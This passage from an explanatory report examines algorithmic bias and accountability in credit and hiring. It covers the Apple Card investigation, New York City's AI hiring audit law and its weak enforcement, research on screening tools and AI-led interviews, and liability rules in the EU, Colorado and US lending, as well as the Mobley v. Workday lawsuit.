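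Better data would require a different compromise on privacy. Relman Colfax, Upstart and the two advocacy groups jointly recommended that lenders report applicants' self-identified race for all consumer loans, as mortgage lenders already do. An independent body could hold the answers so that staff who approve loans never see them. Some applicants would still refuse to answer, perhaps those with the most reason to expect discrimination.

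### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A co-founder of Apple described a similar experience. Many people concluded that the algorithm discriminated against women.

The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated Goldman Sachs, which made the credit decisions. The department analysed data on nearly 400,000 New York applicants using regression, a method that compares people while holding other measured characteristics constant. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar results, and the department found no unlawful discrimination, either intentional or through disparate impact.

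Differences in credit records explained the couples' complaints. Spouses who share their money can still have very different records, for instance if only one of them is named on the mortgage. The bank could identify the reasons for every decision that people had complained to the department about, and none was unlawful.

This is fairly strong evidence against the original accusation, but it addresses a narrower question than the Upstart tests. Relman Colfax compared approval rates without adjusting for credit history, because a legitimate input can still widen a gap that another model would reduce. If women more often have thin files because the mortgage is in their husband's name, an analysis that holds credit history constant will not show the resulting gap. The department's report gives no figures for the unadjusted difference and describes no search for a less discriminatory model, though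 it acknowledges that lawful credit scores can perpetuate past discrimination.

The department was more critical of how the bank had treated its customers. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference in limits to the entrepreneur, and new cardholders had to wait six months before they could appeal. US law didn't require an explanation, because lenders must give reasons for refusals but not for low limits. The bank dropped the waiting period after the complaints and raised both wives' limits to match their husbands'.

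In 2020 Apple and Goldman Sachs began a program that gave some rejected applicants step-by-step instructions for qualifying, such as paying off overdue balances. By the time of the report, more than 70,000 people had enrolled and nearly 5,000 had been approved. The instructions resemble a counterfactual explanation, except that applicants who follow them satisfactorily are approved.

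## Studies of hiring tools in use and of New York's audit law

US mortgage lenders have to report their applicants' race, but large employers report only the make-up of their workforce, so outsiders rarely learn which applicants a hiring tool rejected. New York City tried to change this with Local Law 144, which it has enforced since July 2023. The law was the first in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024).

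### What the law requires

Every year, an employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results by sex, race and ethnicity. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Candidates can ask for another form of assessment, but the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law, such as disability law, requires it.

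The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or similar methods to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that, under the city's tests, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way.

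Small differences in weighting can therefore determine whether the law applies. If an employer gives a software score 40% of the marks, experience 30% and education 30%, the law covers the tool. The law probably doesn't cover the same software if the employer gives its score 40%, a recruiter's rating 40% and education 20%. Employers judge for themselves whether the law applies, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that judgement.

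### Working out an impact ratio

For a tool that selects people, the auditor compares the groups' selection rates. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. In an invented example, 600 White and 400 Black applicants seek a job for which the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers.

| | White applicants | Black applicants | Impact ratio |
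|---|---|---|---|
| Score above the median | 318 (53%) | 182 (45.5%) | 0.86 |
| Score in the top 100 | 68 (11.3%) | 32 (8%) | 0.71 |

The example assumes that both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width. The law requires only the first ratio, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The second ratio, which describes who gets an interview, is below it. For this reason, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) recommend in *Auditing the Audits* that auditors report gaps at every level of the scores.

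Missing data can matter even more. If another 100 applicants hadn't given their race, and all were Black, the rate for Black applicants could be as low as 182/500 (36%) or as high as 282/500 (56%). With the White rate still at 53%, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.69 to above 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8. That is close to a worst case, because it assigns everyone with missing data to one group at a time. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the others, the figure fell to 28%.

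### What the audits leave out

The law doesn't require auditors to test for bias by age, disability or pregnancy. They may also leave out any racial group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which often means Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

The required figures also don't show whether a tool predicts job performance, so a useless tool could have a better ratio than a test that identifies excellent nurses. The city's law sets no minimum ratio and, unlike the federal guidelines, requires no action from an employer whose ratio is low.

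Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in all, and many were hard to interpret. The researchers couldn't tell which job the tool was for in 62% of them. About 16% of the published reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and at least one auditor had generated the scores with a random-number function rather than the real tool.

An audit may also pool data from several employers, which can hide disparities. If a tool recommends 60 of 100 White applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants for one job, and the reverse for another, each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, but the pooled ratio is 1.

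Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a less extreme version of this in the records of pymetrics, a company that screens applicants with online games. Across all jobs, its models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. When the researchers looked at each position separately, about 11% had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. Those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. The company had tried to remove bias from each model before using it. The games contain no names or other obvious signs of race, so a name-swapping test could not have been run on them.

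### Looking for the audits

Wright and colleagues tested whether a job seeker could find the information the law requires. In late 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The team verified the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask what the search had missed.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
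|---|---|---|---|
| Had job openings in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Had none at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

These numbers don't prove that any employer broke the law. An employer without a posted audit may not use such a tool, may not have heard of the law, or may have decided that its tool isn't covered. It may still be waiting for an auditor, may have put its audit where nobody could find it, or may have chosen to hide it. Employers can also send notices by email or post, which the students couldn't see because they didn't apply for jobs. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider can count the employers that comply but not those that don't. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

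Employers also have a reason to withhold bad results. Publishing an impact ratio below 0.8 could help rejected applicants sue under federal law, and a lawsuit might cost far more than the city's fines. Auditors told researchers in a companion study that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. In the audits that Wright and colleagues found, only nine of 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues later reported that 53% of audits contained at least one such ratio. The two results are compatible because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios, but neither set of audits is a fair sample of the tools employers use.

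The city could amend the law to cover any software that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Wright and colleagues recommend this, along with a public repository for the audits. The city could also require every large employer to file a statement each year, even if only to say that it uses no covered tool. A missing statement would then be a violation that anyone could see, and the city could investigate false ones.

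### The Comptroller's audit and the city's response

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits local agencies, published a review of how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the audit law up to June 2025. The department had checked 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies posted results. All 32 companies were known to have published an audit, so the findings don't cover companies that published none.

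The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to make test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even if every call had gone through, people could have complained only if they knew that software had assessed them, and an employer that ignores the law doesn't tell them.

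Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells audits under the law and so gains from stricter enforcement. The department promised clearer instructions for complaints, better training, closer reviews of audits and more use of the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate the possible violations fully. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The lack of evidence is a weak defence, because the department had done little to look for non-compliance and the law makes it hard to see.

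The promised changes should improve the handling of complaints that do arrive. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) still described tighter enforcement as a possibility if the department carried out the recommendations. The city has also passed New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026), which orders a study of how such tools affect city employees, including in hiring, but does not change private employers' duties.

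### A screening model that explores

Some of the evidence suggests that a well-designed hiring tool could serve employers and applicants better than the recruiters it assists. If the tools were useless, employers would have little reason to accept audits and fines, and applicants might prefer a ban.

Most screening models learn from a company's past hires and pick the applicants who look most likely to succeed, which favours people with familiar backgrounds. The company doesn't interview the applicants the model rejects, so there is no data to show whether the model was wrong about them. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) built a model that also gives weight to what the company could learn from an interview.

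Suppose a model gives one applicant a 20% chance of being hired if interviewed, with a margin of error of two percentage points because the company has seen many people like her. It gives a second applicant 18%, with a margin of eight points. An ordinary model would select the first applicant for an interview. The exploring model compares the upper ends of the two ranges, 22% and 26%, and selects the second. Whatever the result of that interview, the next estimate for a similar applicant will be more precise.

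Li and colleagues had records of 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. They trained their models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then simulated which applicants from 2018 to early 2019 each model would have selected for an interview.

| Who chooses | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Estimated share of interviews leading to a hire |
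|---|---|---|
| The company's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Ordinary model | 4.2% | 32% |
| Exploring model | 24.3% | 27% |

Both models would have wasted far fewer interviews than the recruiters did, but they had opposite effects on diversity. The exploring model chose more Black and Hispanic applicants because the company had interviewed few of them and the model's estimates for them were less certain. It had no instruction to favour any group, and a version without data on race, ethnicity or gender still chose more of these applicants than the recruiters did.

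New York's audit would not obviously favor the better model. Black and Hispanic people made up 13% of applicants in the later period. If we treat them as one group, the table implies that their impact ratio was about 0.69 under the recruiters and would be 0.29 under the ordinary model. Under the exploring model, everyone else would have the lower ratio, about 0.47. All three ratios are below four-fifths. An employer that switched to the exploring model might also face complaints from the applicants who lost interviews.

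The models in this study did not choose who was interviewed. The researchers couldn't observe how applicants rejected by recruiters would have done, so they estimated it from similar applicants who were interviewed. That works only if recruiters weren't spotting weaknesses absent from the data. The company assigned résumés to recruiters at random, and the applicants chosen by strict recruiters did no better than those chosen by lenient ones, which supports this assumption. A harder problem is that the study defines "success" as a job offer that the applicant accepted. If the interviewers were biased, the models learned to predict biased decisions. The researchers had performance ratings for only a small number of people hired.

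### Interviews led by AI

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports a live experiment with a recruitment firm. The firm was filling entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines through 48 postings, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025). It received 70,884 applications and randomly assigned the 67,056 eligible ones to an AI voice interviewer, a human interviewer or a choice between the two. The main results compare the 53,660 applications in the first two groups (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, 2026). In every group, human recruiters judged the interviews and decided whom to hire.

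With the AI interviews, job offers rose by 12%, the number of people starting work by 18% and the number still there after 30 days by 17%, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). These are relative increases, so where human interviews would have led to 100 offers, AI interviews led to about 112. Professional recruiters had predicted that the AI interviews would do worse. Nearly four in five applicants who had a choice picked the AI. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical faults disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, applicants found the AI less natural, and recruiters took about twice as long to review its interviews.

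This is the strongest evidence here that a hiring tool can help, because applicants were randomly assigned to interviewers and the outcomes were real jobs. It supports a fairly narrow use of AI, in which the tool asks the questions and people judge the answers. That division may be why the tool did well. Local Law 144 probably wouldn't cover a tool that gives recruiters an interview instead of a score. Thirty days is also a short time to judge a hire.

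Results may differ where applicants have less patience for a long interview. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment in which a company added a 30- to 40-minute AI interview to its ordinary hiring process, and only about a quarter of the applicants it invited finished one. An employer that makes such an interview compulsory should check who drops out, since people with caring duties or a second job may have the most trouble finding time for it.

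### The same rejection at many employers

If one recruiter misjudges an applicant, the applicant can try elsewhere. That protection weakens if many employers buy their screening from the same vendor, which researchers call algorithmic monoculture. If five employers each wrongly reject a good candidate 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the candidate is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If all five use the same model and data, the chance is 20%.

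Bommasani and colleagues measured how often this happens with the pymetrics records, which cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Applicants played 12 or 16 short games that measured traits such as attitude to risk and speed of thought. A separate model for each employer compared their play with the play of at least 50 of its employees. On average the models recommended 58% of applicants. The researchers counted the others as rejected, because employers seldom look further at people the software doesn't recommend. They had no data on employers' final decisions.

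Of the 35,712 people who applied to exactly four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If each position had independently turned away 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, 4% got no recommendation, which was also well above chance but represents only about 21 people.

Shared models explain little of this. Different employers sometimes used the same model, but few people applied to two of them. The reuse of game results probably matters more. The company kept each person's results for 330 days and applied them to every new application, so someone who played badly while ill could be judged on those results for most of a year.

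It is less clear that the vendor caused all the excess rejections. Some applicants are weaker than others, and independent recruiters would also tend to reject them. Bommasani and colleagues tried to address this by using Kline and colleagues' experiment on large US employers as a comparison. In that experiment, repeated rejections were no more common than chance would predict. But Kline and colleagues sent out fictitious résumés designed to be about equally appealing, so there were no weak applicants for employers to agree about. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of a shared vendor from ordinary differences in ability. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measure of applicants' quality.

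The researchers also simulated how 939 applicants would have fared with 495 of the vendor's models. Every applicant had a recommendation from at least 52 models. But an applicant would need to apply for 25 jobs similar to those they had chosen to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, compared with ten if the models' decisions were independent.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) offers a reason to worry less about firms sharing a hiring model. When the number of jobs is fixed, a shared model changes which candidates are left out but not how many. If three firms with one vacancy each rank five candidates identically, the first firm hires the top candidate, and the second and third hire the next two. Two people remain without work, as they would if the firms had ranked the candidates differently.

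That is a good answer to the claim that shared models create unemployment, but a weaker one to the person left out by mistake. Different recruiters make different mistakes, so most people eventually get a fair look. If employers all use one vendor, the same people may be wrongly rejected every time, and they may give up looking for work. This seems a worse way to distribute errors, even if the total number of jobs stays the same.

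Employers can't tell when a tool rejects the same person everywhere, because each sees only its own rejections. The vendor can, so a guideline could require vendors to report how often this happens and to let people retake an assessment sooner or take a different one. Pymetrics gave the researchers its data voluntarily and had no power to block what they published. Bommasani and colleagues fear that their findings may discourage other vendors from sharing theirs, and suggest that legislators consider making such access compulsory.

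## Laws and court cases on who must answer for a decision

An employer that rejects an applicant based on a score from screening software can say that it relied on a vendor and could not inspect the product. The vendor can say that it only supplied the score and that the employer decided how to use it. The recruiter who approved the rejection can blame both. Critics call this an accountability gap, and it can exist even if all three are telling the truth.

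Workday, whose recruiting software many of the largest US companies use, told Fortune (2025) that its tools "do not make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control. Job applicants who are suing Workday for discrimination asked the court to make it hand over its customers' applicant data. A magistrate judge refused in May 2026 because the applicants hadn't shown that Workday controlled the data. Some customers had answered the applicants' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday. Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe the dispute in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, written for a law firm that advises employers.

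The gap in accountability is widest when the law requires proof of intent. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) recounts a hypothetical that Judge Rita Lin put to Workday. In it, a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college to employers who don't know it does this. Workday's lawyer accepted that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. If nobody could sue the vendor either, no one would be liable for the intentional discrimination. The employers could still face a disparate impact claim, which doesn't depend on what anyone knew.

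Lawmakers have tried to settle who must answer for an AI decision. They have given each company its own duties in advance, given rights to the person affected, and made the organization that uses the AI system liable for unjustified results, even if someone else caused them.

| Law | Developer | Deployer | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Manage risks, test and document the system | Follow instructions, oversee and monitor the system | Duties for hiring and credit start in December 2027 |
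| Colorado, 2024 | Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Take reasonable care and assess impacts | Repealed before it took effect |
| Colorado, 2026 | Give deployers technical documents | Give notice, explanations, correction and human review | Due to start in January 2027 |
| US lending rule until 2026 | No direct duty | Answer for unjustified disparate impact | Dropped in July 2026; opponents have sued |

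### Separate duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, classes AI as high-risk if its purpose is to filter job applications, assess people's creditworthiness or price health insurance, among other uses. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", must manage the system's risks, examine the training data for likely bias, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to trained people with the authority to act, and monitor the system in use. A bank that scores individuals' creditworthiness must also assess the system's effects on their rights before first using it.

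A company can't easily avoid a provider's duties by calling itself a deployer. A deployer takes on those duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or puts its own name on it, and a bank that builds its own credit model has the duties of both provider and deployer. Breaches can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for a large company the limit is the higher of the two.

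Even so, a decision can be unfair when everyone involved has carried out their duties. Suppose a vendor tests a ranking tool, finds that it is less accurate for applicants over 55 and says so in the instructions. The employer reads them and assigns a trained recruiter to review the tool's rankings, but the recruiter follows them anyway, as people in the experiments on human review often did. A rejected 58-year-old seeking compensation would have to rely mainly on ordinary discrimination law. The European Commission had proposed a directive to make claims over AI harm easier to prove, but it abandoned the proposal in 2025.

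The duties for hiring and credit were to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment now in force moves them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For high-risk AI under existing EU product-safety laws, which cover many medical devices, the deadline is August 2028.

Supporters of the delay argue that a small vendor can't sensibly redesign its testing for a standard that may change six months later. Companies are expected to show compliance with the Act largely through technical standards, and Orrick notes that problems with those standards helped drive the extension. The argument against the delay is that employers and banks already use these systems, so millions of people will go through them before the duties apply.

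The treatment of older systems is harder to defend than the delay. A system placed on the EU market before December 2027 is exempt from the requirements unless someone substantially modifies it later, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A vendor that releases a résumé-ranking tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would apply to a competitor releasing the same tool in January 2028. The vendor would also have a reason not to change the tool, even if a modest redesign would make it fairer. Market pressure weakens this incentive somewhat, because a credit model that nobody updates becomes less accurate as the economy changes.

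The same amendment should make bias easier to measure, though it doesn't oblige anyone to look for it. Previously the Act gave only providers of high-risk systems a legal basis for using sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect bias. The amendment extends that basis, provided the use is strictly necessary and the company first considers alternatives such as synthetic data.

### Colorado's two laws

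In 2024, Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the US. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable discrimination, and deployers to carry out regular impact assessments. A company that found and fixed a violation would have had a defence if it was following a voluntary standard, either NIST's risk management framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

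None of this took effect, because lawmakers postponed the start from February to June 2026 and Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, in May. According to the law firm DWT's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the new duties apply when an automated tool "materially influences" a decision about work, credit, insurance, health care or certain other services. A tool does this if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking people. This test is broader than the one in New York City's hiring law, which may not cover a tool if the employer gives another criterion equal weight.

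People will get a notice that a company uses such a tool. If the decision goes against them, the company has 30 days to explain it and the tool's role in it. They can then ask the company to correct inaccurate data, such as a wrong employment date, and have a person reconsider the decision. The law doesn't require companies to correct predictions or scores, such as an applicant's ranking.

The definition of human review is unusually careful. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision and have access to the main factors behind the output. They must also consider the relevant evidence and not simply defer to the tool. As written, the definition addresses several of the weaknesses that experiments have found. But companies only have to offer review "to the extent commercially reasonable", and how the attorney general interprets that phrase could matter more than the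 definition. If a large employer rejects 100,000 applicants, 10% of them ask for review and each review takes 20 minutes, the employer needs about 3,300 hours of staff time, which it may well say is unreasonable.

#### Dividing the blame afterwards

The new law also divides liability by relative fault when someone sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. If a court awarded a rejected applicant $100,000 and found the vendor 60% responsible and the employer 40%, the vendor would owe $60,000 and the employer $40,000. The vendor generally wouldn't be liable if the employer had used the tool for something outside its documented purpose, such as using a personality test designed for sales staff to choose nurses.

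Vendors often have more bargaining power than their customers and can ask them to cover the cost of any lawsuit. Colorado voids such contract terms if they would shift a company's liability for its own discrimination, which protects small deployers and gives vendors a reason to test their products.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, so nobody can sue for a breach of them. If the problem can be fixed, the company usually gets 60 days to fix it first. Most health care organisations are largely exempt, and insurers that already follow Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms generally count as compliant. The law will therefore help a rejected job applicant much more than a patient left off a care programme because of a risk score.

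#### Was the retreat justified?

Polis had complained in 2024 that the first law created a "complex compliance regime", and technology companies strongly opposed it. They had a fair point about uncertainty, because a bank with a duty to take reasonable care against discrimination still doesn't know whether to equalise approval rates or error rates, and it usually can't do both. Regular assessments can also become paperwork that nobody reads.

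Colorado gave up the duty to look for patterns in a tool's decisions. The screening tool described earlier rejects anyone with a two-year gap in their work history, and so turns away far more women than men. A rejected woman would receive an accurate explanation. Her data would contain no error to correct, and a conscientious reviewer might agree that the gap counted against her. The employer could honor every individual right without anyone noticing that the tool affects women and men differently. An impact assessment might have revealed this, because it would have required someone to look at the applicants as a group.

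The new law may itself be delayed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 act, and the state agreed not to enforce that act or its replacement until the court had ruled on a request for an injunction. DWT expected the 1 January start date to hold unless the court granted the injunction.

### US lenders and the effects test

For decades, Regulation B, a US lending rule, recognised an "effects test" borrowed from *Griggs*, the Supreme Court's 1971 decision on job tests. Under this test, a lender could be liable for a model with an unjustified disparate impact, even if a vendor had built the model and nobody had intended the result.

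The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau dropped the disparate-impact test in a rule that took effect in July 2026. Lenders are still liable for disparate treatment, which includes deliberately using a neutral-looking input as a stand-in for race. If a bank could switch to a model that approves more Black applicants at a small cost in profit, a refused applicant could previously argue that the bank should have done so. The applicant would now have to show that the bank meant to discriminate.

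The Bureau bases its case mostly on the wording of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits, but it lacks the phrases about effects that the Supreme Court has relied on to allow disparate impact claims over jobs and housing. Supporters of the change also argue that fear of such claims pushes lenders to balance their approvals by race, which can itself be discriminatory.

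Opponents, who have challenged the rule in court, can reply that the official commentary had long cited evidence that Congress intended an effects test. They have an even stronger policy argument, which is that a law covering only intent will miss the most likely way for a credit model to discriminate. A model can combine thousands of inputs into a stand-in for race even if no one designed it to. Such a law also gives lenders a reason not to test their models, because a lender that never tests has no record of knowing about a gap.

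Judges will have to interpret the act themselves, because a 2024 Supreme Court decision ended their deference to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. That weakens the Bureau's new position as much as its old one. Even if the challengers win, borrowers refused credit in the meantime may get nothing, because the act protects lenders that relied in good faith on an official rule, including one that a court later strikes down.

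The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims, so mortgage applicants can still bring them under that law. People seeking a credit card, car loan or student loan have to rely on state law.

### State rules still in force

States have kept or added rules on hiring while the federal government has withdrawn. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in effect, and specifically from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must also tell people when they use AI for hiring and certain other decisions. Because the ban covers effects, applicants don't need to know who, if anyone, intended to discriminate.

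California's regulations, in force since October 2025, come closer to addressing the problem of the absent vendor. They treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent, even if it uses an automated system. Employers must keep the relevant records for four years. A court may consider whether a company tested for bias, how good the tests were and what it did about the results. Testing can therefore count in a company's favor, but the regulations set no fixed limit on the gap in outcomes between groups.

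Connecticut's SB 5, which took effect on 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, calls this the strictest provision on employer liability in any US state. It may change less than that suggests, because employers elsewhere can't escape their duties by delegating them either. Its main practical value is probably that a manager can understand it without a lawyer.

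In California, only a doctor or other qualified professional may refuse health insurance coverage because a treatment isn't medically necessary. Federal rules for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance programme for older Americans, require insurers to consider each patient's circumstances. In 2024, the government told insurers that they couldn't end a patient's care based only on an algorithm's prediction of how long it should last.

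A national employer therefore faces different duties in different states, and often the simplest solution is to follow the strictest rules everywhere. Companies reasonably dislike this, but states can learn from one another's mistakes and also from their own, as Colorado did. It is unclear how long this arrangement will last, because a presidential order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

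### What each stage of a lawsuit establishes

Courts clarify laws like these by applying them, but there have been few cases about AI. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, says this is likely because many applicants don't know that an employer used AI and because suing over new technology is complicated.

The cases that do exist are easy to misread, because most of the rulings come before anyone has proved anything.

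| Stage | What the judge decides | What this establishes about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Motion to dismiss | Whether the claim would be valid if the allegations were true | Nothing |
| Preliminary certification | Whether people plausibly share a claim and should hear about the case | Nothing |
| Later certification or decertification | Whether the evidence allows one trial for everyone | Usually little, though the filings may contain useful facts |
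| Summary judgment or trial | Whether the evidence supports the claim | Possibly a finding on how it behaved |
| Settlement | Often nothing beyond approving the terms | What one side alleged and the other promised |

News reports can make an early ruling sound like a verdict. A March 2026 order in the Workday case was widely discussed, but the employment lawyer Bussing read it and summed it up as "not much, carry on" in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*.

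### Can a vendor be the employer's agent?

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleged that since 2017 he had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's software and had gotten none of them. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that closely matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor.

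US job discrimination law mainly covers employers and employment agencies, and Workday was neither in the ordinary sense. Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, a history of the case, records that Judge Lin dismissed the first complaint in January 2024 because it didn't adequately support any theory that would make Workday liable. Mobley filed a more detailed complaint, and in July 2024 the judge let part of the case continue.

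The judge rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because agencies find workers for employers and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the statutes define an employer to include "any agent" of one, and she held that a company can be an agent if an employer hands over a traditional part of its job to that company, such as deciding whom to reject. Mobley's complaint alleged that Workday's customers had done this. She saw no reason to treat software differently from a person reviewing résumés.

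The judge also said that if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and delete everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker isn't the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in choosing whom to hire. Many products fall between that spreadsheet and a tool that rejects people automatically. One example is a tool that marks a résumé as a "good" or "low" match and leaves the rest to a recruiter, which resembles what Workday says it sells.

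The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. Mobley had argued that Workday knew its tools had unequal effects, but under the case law, knowing about an effect isn't the same as intending it. The surviving claims alleged disparate impact, a type of claim that US lending rules no longer recognise. The EEOC had supported Mobley, citing guidance on algorithms that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

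A ruling on 22 June 2026 expanded the software vendor Workday's potential liability under California law. Workday argued that its liability should depend on whether its customers were liable. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the judge disagreed, holding that an agent is directly liable for its own part in the hiring process. She also let people outside California bring claims under the state's law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She allowed one plaintiff to argue that the software treats gaps in a work history as a sign of illness, but dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants, only because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it.

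These rulings close much of the gap in the law. They also seem right in principle, since the vendor is often the only party that can see how its tool treats applicants across many employers. Vendors can fairly object that they don't control how customers set up a tool. Dividing liability by relative fault, as Colorado does, would meet that objection better than freeing vendors from liability altogether.

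### A hundred rejections as evidence

The judge found that Mobley's record of rejections, together with his other allegations, made discrimination plausible. The record would be weak evidence at a trial. The plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications.

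If every application had that same 7.6% chance of success, independently of the others, the probability that a person who sent 100 would fail every time would be 0.924¹⁰⁰, or about one in 2,700. But chances vary, and someone with a 2% chance per application would have about a 13% chance of failing all 100 times. With so many applicants, thousands of people of every age and race would have a record like Mobley's even if the software were fair.

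The rejection at 1:50 a.m. suggests automation, but it doesn't show that Workday's AI was responsible. An employer can set a simple rule that rejects anyone who answers "no" to a question about a required licence. Mobley's résumé mentions Morehouse College, a historically Black institution, but that doesn't show which way any bias ran. Some of the language models that Karvonen and Marks tested favoured candidates with a Morehouse connection. Workday's tools are different products, and only data on how they scored real applicants could show the direction of any bias.

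### The motion to break up the collective

More than 15,000 people have joined Mobley's claim that the software disadvantages applicants aged 40 and over. The claim is a "collective action", which people must choose to join, whereas a class action usually includes everyone who fits the description unless they opt out.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed applicants to pursue the claim as a group in May 2025. The standard at that stage is low, and certification mainly means that other applicants receive a notice inviting them to join. Workday argued that its customers used the tools in different ways and that applicants had different qualifications. The judge replied that all the applicants shared one central question, whether the recommendation system had a disparate impact on people over 40.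 Workday also warned that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. She answered that the scale of an alleged wrong was no reason not to notify the people it may have harmed.

Workday can now ask for a stricter review of the evidence, and did so in two filings on 10 November 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that they oppose the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes and seek to break up the age collective. To belong to the collective, a person must show that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. It adds that two companies built the three features at issue, using different data, and that each customer decides whether to switch them on.

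Workday also compares the outcomes the plaintiffs reported from 112 employers that had enabled one of the features with those from nearly 500 that hadn't. The outcomes were the same, rejection or silence. A harmful tool should make results worse where it is switched on, but the plaintiffs' accounts leave little room for a difference to appear, because people who join a lawsuit about rejection have mostly been unsuccessful everywhere. A proper test would compare all older and younger applicants at both sets of employers.

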